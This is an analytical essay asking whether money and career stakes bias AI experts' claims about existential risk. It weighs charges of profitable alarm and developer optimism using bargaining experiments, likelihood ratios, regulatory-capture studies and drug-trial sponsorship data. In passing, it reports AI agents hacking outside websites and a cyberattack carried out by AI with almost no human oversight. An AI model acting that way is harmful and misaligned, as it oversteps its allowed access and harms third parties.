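# Do incentives bias AI experts? The charges of profitable alarm and developer optimism

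## What are the two charges, and when does a motive count against a claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how dangerous AI could become. Some think it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human control. Others think this is very unlikely. Few people outside the field can check the technical reasoning, so the public and its legislators rely on experts. Many of those experts have a conflict of interest, meaning a stake in money, career or standing that could bias their judgement, whether or not it does. Some work for, or own shares in, frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Others are paid by organisations that exist to study or reduce the danger. Critics have based two accusations on these facts.

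The alarm charge is that people make or exaggerate warnings about AI because they gain from them. Suppose the chief executive of a frontier company tells a legislature that AI could escape human control, and that the government should license the firms that build it. A critic will point out that the warning also advertises the company's product by implying that it is powerful. The critic may add that licences would burden small competitors more than the executive's own firm, which would be regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun have both accused large AI companies of something like this. Other critics aim the charge at safety researchers, whose grants and standing depend on there being a danger to study.

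The optimism charge is that AI developers underrate the danger because their income and self-respect depend on their work being safe. Suppose an engineer at a frontier company reads an argument that nobody will be able to control the systems she is building. If she accepts it, she may have to resign, give up her shares and think worse of her last ten years of work, whereas finding a flaw in it would let her go back to work. People who make this charge often quote the novelist Upton Sinclair, who remarked how hard it is to make a man understand a thing if understanding it would cost him his pay.

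The charge of profitable alarm implies that the danger is smaller than the warnings suggest, and the charge of developer optimism implies that it is larger than developers admit. The charges could be true of different people, but both can also fit the same person. An executive may gain from talk of danger that makes his product sound formidable and also from reassurances that keep regulators away.

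### Lying, selection and motivated reasoning

An expert's stated view can match the expert's interest for several reasons, and both charges tend to run them together.

The crudest is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) call AI executives two-faced in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival but, by their account, left that threat out of the concerns he listed for Congress in 2023. An omission is not quite a lie, and the example fits poorly with the alarm charge because Altman talked about extinction less in front of people who could regulate him.

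A selection effect is a pattern that arises from who enters a group, without the group changing anyone's mind, so it requires no dishonesty. A student who concludes that AI could be catastrophic looks for a job in safety research, while a classmate who finds the idea silly goes off to build models. Ten years later each holds the view that suits their employer, though neither has changed it to fit the job. The same problem arises in studying lawyers, who tend to be too confident in their clients' cases. *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012) points out that lawyers often choose their field, side, firm and clients, so the confidence may have come before the case. Selection mostly makes headcounts less informative. Nearly everyone at a safety organisation thinks the danger is serious, but their agreement is weak evidence because the sceptics never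 applied. Selection does much less to undermine the reasons any one member gives.

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. The classic account is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which reviewed a large body of experiments and separated the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer. People who want only to be accurate generally think harder, and often better. People who want a particular answer try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but they search memory for facts and rules that favour the answer and judge evidence by rules that support it. They feel objective because they have reasons, and they do not realise that with a different wish they would have remembered different things. In one study Kunda describes, people whom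 researchers had persuaded that toothbrushing was bad for them reported having brushed less often lately than people who had heard the opposite.

Kunda gave equal weight to the limits of this process. People reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that looks reasonable to them, and often they cannot. Subjects who had endorsed a law restricting free speech became less hostile to it than a control group, but they still opposed it. This suggests that a motive will distort judgment most where the evidence is ambiguous. The evidence on existential risk from AI is highly ambiguous, since there is no record of past cases to consult. A clever person can find respectable arguments for being worried or unworried, whichever they prefer.

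### An experiment with stakes handed out at random

AI researchers are not assigned to their jobs at random, so a match between job and opinion cannot by itself distinguish motivated reasoning from selection. Experimenters can assign roles at random. The best-known example is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, a 1995 study by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues. They gave pairs of subjects the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Each subject guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Delay cost both sides legal fees, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

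The experiment varied when subjects learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant. Some learned their role before they read the file, while others read the file and made both judgements first, then learned their role just before negotiating (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Both groups ended up with the same stake and the same information, but only the first could read the testimony as a party to the case. If bias arises while people take in the evidence, that group should disagree more and settle less. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) later summed up the 1995 result in *Creating Convergence* as showing that self-serving bias was a cause of the failures to settle, not merely associated with them.

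Related experiments on the same lawsuit measured the size of the effect. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that in the 1993 version, with 160 students, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did and put a fair settlement $17,709 higher. Those gaps are large relative to an award of about $30,000. In the 1997 study, the gap in predictions was $21,783, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. When Babcock and colleagues asked subjects to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, the gap fell to $4,676 and the failure rate to 4%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected to see it in their opponent and thought themselves immune. Two camps of AI experts who accuse each other of this bias may likewise overlook it in themselves.

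Taking a side can bias people's judgment even when little money is involved. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had law students argue a mock Supreme Court case in class. Over half of those arguing for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with under a fifth of those arguing for the other side. For most of the students, the exercise took 40 minutes or less. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, had subjects advise the buyer or the seller of a company, then paid them extra for a private valuation close to that of a neutral panel. The panel valued the company at $14 million, while sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, so the advisers seem to have believed what they had been arguing. The buyers' advisers thought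 their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but it was $4.2 million below the panel's. Whether advisers earned a flat fee or a share of the outcome made no significant difference to their private valuations.

In that last result, working on somebody's behalf was enough to tilt people's judgements, so being unpaid does not make a campaigner neutral. This is a problem for both charges as people usually state them, because they focus mostly on salaries and shares.

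These findings may not carry over fully to AI, since most of the subjects were students playing for small sums. Professional auditors in the study by Moore and colleagues showed the same bias, but it was modest. They approved a firm's doubtful accounts 29% of the time when they imagined working for the firm, and 21% when they imagined working for an outside investor. Spamann also doubts that advocates' bias should be called "motivated reasoning", because it persists after the role, and any motive that came with it, has ended. People may simply be fitting the evidence into a coherent story for the side they started on. The distinction matters little to a listener, since the judgement is skewed either way. It matters more for remedies, because removing the money might not remove the bias.

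### What a motive does to the weight of a statement

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim just because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but he was right about the structure. People commit this fallacy when they argue that AI cannot be dangerous because companies profit from saying it is.

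Discounting an expert's testimony because of a motive is different from concluding that the claim is false. If the expert gives an argument, a listener can check its steps, and it doesn't matter who the expert works for. But if the expert only says "trust me, this is dangerous", the only evidence is the expert's word. A motive is then relevant because the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the expert's statements match the truth. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is useless as a guide to the weather, but the fault doesn't show that the temperature is not 20 degrees.

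The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It measures how many times as likely someone is to make a statement if it is true as if it is false. Multiplying a listener's initial odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. If a listener starts out 10% confident that the danger from AI is serious, the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose a disinterested expert would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were serious and 0.2 if it were not. The expert's warning then has a ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The numbers here and in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

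| What the listener hears | Probability if the danger is serious | Probability if it is not | Ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, disinterested speaker | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Warning, speaker who would warn almost regardless | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Warning against the speaker's interest | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% |
| Reassurance, disinterested speaker | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3% |
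| Reassurance, developer who would reassure almost regardless | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |

The speaker who would warn almost regardless of the danger raises the listener's estimate only from 10% to 12%. So if the alarm charge is right about a particular speaker, it cancels most of the warning's effect. The estimate would fall below 10% only if the speaker were more likely to warn when the danger is not serious than when it is. For example, a firm might talk freely about catastrophe only while it is sure that no regulator will find grounds to close it down. Showing that a firm behaves this way would take separate evidence.

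A developer's motive weakens its reassurance in the same way. The reassurance lowers the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to a little over 8%, while the same words from a disinterested speaker would lower it to about 3%. The developer's motive is not evidence that the danger is real. A critic who becomes more worried only because a company says "our systems are safe" makes the same mistake as someone who becomes less worried only because a person who profits from alarm gives a warning.

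Listeners learn more when an expert doesn't say what their incentives would predict. Suppose the developer in the table pointedly declines to offer reassurance. The chance of that is 0.25 if there is a danger and 0.1 if there isn't, so the listener should raise their estimate of the danger from 10% to about 22%. A warning against the speaker's interest is even stronger evidence, because few people would give one without believing it.

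An expert's ratio depends partly on the source of the bias. A practised liar's ratio may be close to 1. If Kunda is right, a motivated reasoner's ratio should usually be further from 1, because strong contrary evidence can still change their mind. An expert who chose the job because of a view they already held may, considered individually, be nearly as informative as a disinterested one.

### Arguments, and readers who cannot judge them

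Yudkowsky and Soares would rather people stopped discussing motives and looked at the technology. They write that whether executives talk about risk to drum up hype or to look responsible has no bearing on how smart machines would behave. The danger may be real or unreal whether or not talking about it is profitable. They allow that executives' motives can tell us a little about how far to trust them, but finding out about the danger requires asking questions such as whether anyone could build an AI that stayed friendly after it became smarter than humans.

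This is logically correct, and it defeats the alarm charge as an argument that AI is safe. But it is less useful to most people. A legislator or voter who cannot tell a good argument about machine goals from a plausible bad one will rely on somebody's word, and then the speaker's motives are part of the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognise this. On the same page they appeal to a Nobel laureate, whistleblowers and hundreds of worried researchers, and they stress that they and others were giving warnings years before the AI companies existed, with no corporate incentive to do so. These are sensible appeals to testimony, but they also make it reasonable to ask what other incentives the speakers had.

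Another objection to explaining experts' views by their interests is that the explanation is too easy to vary. Safety researchers supposedly believe in the danger because their status depends on it, and developers supposedly deny it because their profits depend on denying it. The claim about safety researchers could be made just as easily about people who warn of nuclear war or climate change. This form of explanation would have fitted whatever the experts had said, so it gives no reason to think they are wrong in this case.

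This seems right about the charges when people make them without supporting evidence, as they mostly do. Interests probably do have some effect, as the bargaining experiments suggest, but whoever makes the charge has to point to evidence that could have come out differently, such as whether the expert held the view before the stake existed or kept it after giving the stake up.

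## Do people who warn about AI gain from warning?

Critics suspect that people who warn about AI do so to gain favourable regulation, free advertising or grants. They also suspect AI companies of wanting to draw attention away from harm they already cause. Each accusation implies that the accused will behave in a certain way, which can now be checked against several years of their behaviour.

### Rules that shut out competitors

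Andrew Ng, who cofounded the Google Brain research team, said in October 2023 that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source, as Business Insider reported. Open-source developers give their models away, and a licensing law could stop a small group of them from releasing anything. Ng's *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* calls this an attempt to "pull up the ladder". Ng also made an argument that didn't depend on motives. He multiplied his guesses for the probability of three steps (a leading AI goes rogue, other AIs fail to stop it, and it gains the means to kill everyone) and got a 1 in 10 million chance of human extinction over a century.

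Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made the same accusation that autumn. He wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post quoted by Tangermann in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. In late 2025, after Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight and a US senator called for tougher rules, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to get rid of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Ng's 2026 letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts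 the Public* is more careful. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, and accuses only companies that seek regulatory capture or want to promote the power of their technology.

Until recently, most leaders of large technology companies played down fears about AI, which is not what we would expect if fear of extinction served their companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Two years earlier, he had reportedly asked Elon Musk to tone down his warnings, in case they led lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI takeover overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, said that he had never worried about the technology. At the end of 2024, Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who had said plainly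 that AI could cause extinction. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said so too, but OpenAI and Anthropic were younger companies and Google DeepMind was a subsidiary.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have placed binding safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it in 2024, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Companies that were using fear to obtain regulation would not normally fight the first serious attempt at it, so the opposition is some evidence against the capture theory. The bill is an imperfect test, however, because it exempted cheaper models and so gave large companies little protection from small ones.

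The companies may even want less regulation than they publicly support. Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that many firms supporting AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025) gives the same impression, though it is based on public information.

Wei and colleagues also explain that scholars now count as capture cases where an industry gets rules weakened, left unenforced or never written, as well as heavy rules that keep newcomers out. In early 2024 the researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts in government, universities and civil society, none of them then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and one of those said regulatory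 barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The experts described companies deciding which problems legislators discuss (15 of 17 interviews), lobbying legislators directly (13) and funding academic research (10). Most did not think industry had already captured US policy.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), a larger study of news coverage by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, found a similar pattern. It sorted the industry's tactics into 27 types and identified 249 instances in 100 articles. Among the arguments that companies and governments used to justify these tactics, "regulation stifles innovation" was the most common, appearing in 16% of articles, followed by complaints about red tape. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI is too dangerous to leave to small firms. The counts are rough, since two annotators working separately chose exactly the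 same labels for only 21 of the 100 articles and settled the rest by discussion. The study makes no claim about whether the tactics changed any law.

Both studies rest on evidence from before mid-2025, and the companies' position has since changed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all published proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the government, that would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, to certify companies and countries. All three companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through certification, which start-ups would find much harder.

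The 2024 argument that companies can't be using fear to get regulation, because they oppose regulation, no longer works for these three. But that doesn't make the capture theory right. The proposals target a small class of very powerful models, which would spare most small developers. The companies also had an ordinary reason to want a settled procedure, since the US government had twice stepped in at short notice that summer to restrict or delay their models. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues of a subtler motive, which is that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to catch up while it spends nothing more.

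Regulatory capture can also happen when everybody means well. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that legislators in a hurry to protect the public turn to the dominant companies because they have the expertise. On this view, we can learn more from the details of a proposed rule than from the sincerity of the person proposing it. For example, an agency with the power to stop Anthropic's next release would constrain the company, while a certificate for tests it already runs would not.

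### Danger as a sales pitch

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies it to warnings of extinction. He thinks these warnings signal to investors that AI deserves an extraordinary share of society's resources. Serazio (2026) argues similarly in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, joking that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Neither argument depends on anyone lying. Seymour accepts that the researchers giving warnings believe them, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the pitch "intentional or not".

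If talk of danger helps sell AI, companies should mention danger in their advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs, as one would expect in advertisements for any office software. Nvidia did not need to appeal to fear either. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven while the company's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion.

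A better test came in autumn 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to investors. The filing mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It gave 93 of its 335 pages to risks of all kinds, while the rocket and AI company SpaceX had used 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so a long list is weak evidence that Anthropic uses warnings to sell itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought that Anthropic had played the danger down and tried to sound like a normal company (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In the video for investors, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" and added that the company must manage the risks carefully.

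Anthropic's founders did also mention danger to prospective shareholders, telling them that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. An investor who believes this has a reason to prefer Anthropic to a careless competitor. Seymour notices the same reasoning in the founding of OpenAI, whose backers feared what DeepMind might do under Google's ownership. This seems to me the most plausible commercial use of a warning, because it advertises the company as the safe supplier of a dangerous product.

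Share prices give mixed evidence about whether warnings pay. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk supported him. On the next trading day Nvidia fell 3.3% and its competitor AMD fell 4%, according to *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Japan, according to *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (凤凰网, 2026). Yet Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) suggests that investors were separating companies that depend on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. A slowdown might therefore benefit a company that buys a lot of chips, provided that its competitors slow down too. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, argued against slowing down, according to *Anthropic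 Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (Slashdot, 2026).

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). On 18 November, the day before trading was due to begin, the company priced its public offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued it at $1.5 trillion, and the offering raised $81 billion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). Amodei's warnings did not ruin the sale. They may have helped, but Anthropic was also growing very fast and had become profitable, and nobody can know what the shares would have sold for without the warnings.

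### Attention to present harms

Another complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this complaint in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026). She pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The same article lists other subjects that companies might prefer to avoid, including surveillance, environmental damage from data centres, and incidents in which their own AI agents hacked outside websites.

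Some of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had seen companies steer discussion like this. One said that attention to generated text and images let military and police uses go unexamined. The distraction in that case was an everyday use of AI, not the risk of extinction.

Extinction would also be an odd subject to choose for calming the public. Ng's 2026 letter describes a large British study of messages meant to raise alarm about AI, in which extinction largely failed to move people while warfare and the environment did better. That suggests extinction was unlikely to draw much public attention away from other subjects, at least before autumn 2026. Then a single resignation at Anthropic led to weeks of coverage, and other subjects may have lost space. Showing that they did would require evidence that attention to them fell, which Shoker and Seymour do not offer.

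### Money and standing at nonprofits

Ng told the Senate that nonprofits have a financial incentive "to create phantoms" and then raise funds to fight them, and that individuals gain visibility and speaking fees. Sacks refers to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, which is mostly about the industry ties of people who make such accusations, Johnston (2026) acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

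Greed is a poor explanation for warnings from researchers who could work at a frontier company. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, and Daniel Kokotajlo did much the same in 2024. A nonprofit salary is small compared with shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But this defence covers only people who had that choice. A campaigner or policy analyst with no offer from OpenAI may well earn more and have more influence than they would in their next best job.

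The institutional incentive is harder to dismiss. A nonprofit that decided the danger was small would have to find a new purpose or close, and its staff would have to tell donors that they had been wrong. This incentive can matter even if nobody there makes up a danger. The valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues suggests that modest salaries don't protect against it either.

### Did the warnings come before the money?

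In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who think warnings about AI are a corporate plot. He says that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the plot would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander bases his claim about outside experts partly on a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and partly on famous individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize with LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning about extinction in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That's wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander says a few lines earlier. Hinton is a better example of someone who spoke more freely after leaving a company. Bengio, a professor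 in Montreal, fits the claim. Worried outsiders show that experts can worry about AI without a company salary, though outsiders can have reputations at stake too.

The history of the leaders' beliefs is stronger evidence. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a discussion of strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and by Alexander's account Amodei wasn't working in technology. The 62-page record of the discussion is better evidence of his interest in the question than of his opinion at the time, because people can discuss a danger without thinking it likely. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he said in a podcast interview that he hoped competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety.

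Amodei also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. If this is right, Amodei was arguing for coordination when at least one colleague thought it was commercially useless. His 2026 call for a slower pace is therefore hard to explain as something he thought up for the share sale.

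A long-held belief can still become profitable. Investors may have given Amodei money partly because his fears made him sound serious about what AI could do. In that case, his fears would have helped put him in charge of a rich company without the money changing his mind. The share sale could also have affected when he spoke and which remedies he favoured. Altman's public statements became less alarming as OpenAI grew, which suggests that a leader's early statements don't determine what he will say later.

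Some versions of the alleged plot would indeed be foolish. Calling for a slowdown lowered the share price of a major OpenAI investor and annoyed the government that would have to grant any favours. Trump called fears of AI taking over "a HOAX". But this objection applies only to the claim that there is a plot. Seymour and Serazio say that sincere warnings happen to be good advertising, which can be true even if nobody planned it.

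### What people gave up

A costly signal is a sacrifice that supports a stated belief because someone without the belief would be unlikely to make it. Several people who warn about AI have given something up, but how much is less clear than their admirers suggest.

Hinton gave up his job at Google, but he was 75 and already famous. Leaving probably cost him little money, and it removed a reason for others to doubt him. Kokotajlo took a larger risk when he left OpenAI, because he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company even though this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat to his shares after the terms became public. That hardly weakens the evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused.

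Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, though the sum is uncertain because employees who leave a company often keep the shares they have already earned. He left about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which is a strange time to leave for anyone mainly interested in money. His announcement gained him a great deal of attention, with 173 million views by Johnston's count, but he can't have relied on that beforehand.

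These acts are good evidence that the people concerned believed what they said, but much weaker evidence that they were right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken causes. There is also a selection effect, because someone who leaves over safety makes the news, while a colleague who studies the same systems and becomes less worried just keeps working.

Signing the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) required much less sacrifice. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so few junior employees can have feared for their jobs. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, and none promised to slow down at once. They explained that competition discourages any single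 company from slowing down, and Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. That position is reasonable if the danger is real, and it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead. OpenAI has announced that it paused training of its most advanced models, which would be a better signal than the statement if the pause lasted long enough for the company to lose customers or fall behind its competitors.

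### What is left of the charge

The idea that companies made up the danger to sell software or win regulation doesn't fit the evidence. Too many people believed in the danger before they could profit from it, or kept believing in it when doing so was likely to cost them money, and for years the richest companies preferred to deny it. The accusation of distraction is unproven. Regulatory capture remains a serious possibility now that leading companies are helping to design the rules, though the record gives at least as much reason to watch for rules that are too weak.

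A firm can both believe a warning and profit from it, as Anthropic probably does. Its interests are more likely to bias the conclusions it draws from the danger than its belief that the danger exists. Believing that AI might kill everyone is awkward for a company that builds it. The company can justify continuing only by also believing that careful people had therefore better build it first, so readers should want stronger arguments for that conclusion than for the warning itself.

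## Does building AI make people underrate its dangers?

Critics of AI developers quote Upton Sinclair's remark that a man's pay can stop him from understanding something. Sinclair recalled telling this to audiences during his failed 1934 campaign for governor of California in his book *I, Candidate for Governor: And How I Got Licked*, which some Californian newspapers serialised that December. Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* found the passage in the Oakland Tribune of 11 December. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the line to AI researchers and investors in their 2025 book, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already made a longer argument based on it.

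### Salary and self-worth

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists what an AI researcher could lose if development slowed, including reputation, funding, stock options and future opportunities. Admitting that the product might be unsafe would invite regulation and outside review. Researchers also fear that one concession would lead to others, starting with safety work that puts them behind competitors and ending with a ban on their research. Yampolskiy has some direct evidence of this fear. After he co-wrote a paper on how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted the authors with concerns about its effect on AI funding.

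He also compares the AI industry to tobacco and oil companies. This comparison is weaker because he says the oil companies knew the truth, which makes them liars, whereas the man in Sinclair's remark really doesn't understand.

Money is only part of the argument. Yampolskiy quotes Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who thinks that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) threatens people's sense of self-worth. It may be hard to feel useful if computers will soon do everything better, so some people will reject the idea even if it is true. Alan Turing described a similar reaction in 1950 as the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". Turing rightly thought this argument too flimsy to need refuting, but some people may still form their opinions this way.

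Baum's point applies to surgeons and novelists as much as to AI developers, but developers also have to consider whether their own work has done harm. Bengio described this from experience in 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI and understood the argument, but he went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and over the following winter and spring he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. He writes that people who want to see themselves as good find it painful to think they may have contributed to something very destructive, and will tend to take comfort in reassuring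 arguments.

Few people admit to this kind of bias, which makes Bengio's account valuable. But he also had an ordinary reason not to worry, since the systems in his laboratory were very incompetent, and he can't know how much of his calm came from that and how much from bias. If he was biased, it didn't stop him from changing his mind within months once the evidence changed. He suspects that he is still biased, and asks people on both sides to consider what makes them certain.

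People who accuse AI developers of being too optimistic also have a stake in the debate. Yampolskiy acknowledges that he would benefit if AI safety research flourished, and suggests that scientists from outside the field should judge the evidence. In *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?*, Soares and Yudkowsky say that donations pay their salaries and that their book might bring in more donations, but that they would love to be wrong.

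### Fast progress and safe progress

A critic who calls developers optimistic may mean that they expect AI to improve quickly or that they expect it to be safe. Expecting rapid progress helps a company raise money and recruit, but a company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer to tell legislators that powerful systems are a long way off. Expecting AI to be safe suits nearly all developers, except perhaps a company that advertises itself as more careful than its competitors.

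It is harder to believe both that human-level AI will arrive soon and that it will be safe than to believe either alone. Bengio had felt safe largely because human-level AI seemed distant, and a developer who promises investors that it will arrive soon cannot use that reason. Turing's objection is also of little use to an AI company, since accepting it means accepting that the product cannot work. Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, compares AI researchers who deny that their field will succeed to a bus driver who drives toward a cliff as fast as he can and promises that the fuel will run out first.

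Some executives have expressed great hopes for AI and very little fear of it. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that AI might be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or about it arriving fast. The same year, Jensen Huang of Nvidia predicted that AI would be able to reason within two or three years. He has compared AI to microwave ovens, but he also said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, a precaution that doesn't fit the comparison. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, 2024) collects these statements, which are close to what we would expect from people whose companies profit when customers buy more AI and regulators leave it alone.

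It has become much harder to take comfort in the idea that powerful AI is far away, now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In late 2026, a developer who wants reassurance mostly has to believe that people will be able to control very capable systems. The evidence on that is still ambiguous enough that wanting reassurance could affect what the developer concludes.

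### What drug trials show about sponsors

Medical researchers have measured how findings vary with a sponsor's interests. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The papers compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors, and covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

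Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

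Standard checks for badly run trials did not explain the difference. Industry studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the treatment. Bias can enter before a trial begins, for example if the company compares its drug with a weak alternative, or afterward, when someone interprets the results. Conclusions agreed with the results less often in industry studies than in others (ratio 0.83).

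A newer analysis, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found a similar pattern among 409 trials with industry funding. When industry was the only funder, 92% of trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% when other funders also contributed.

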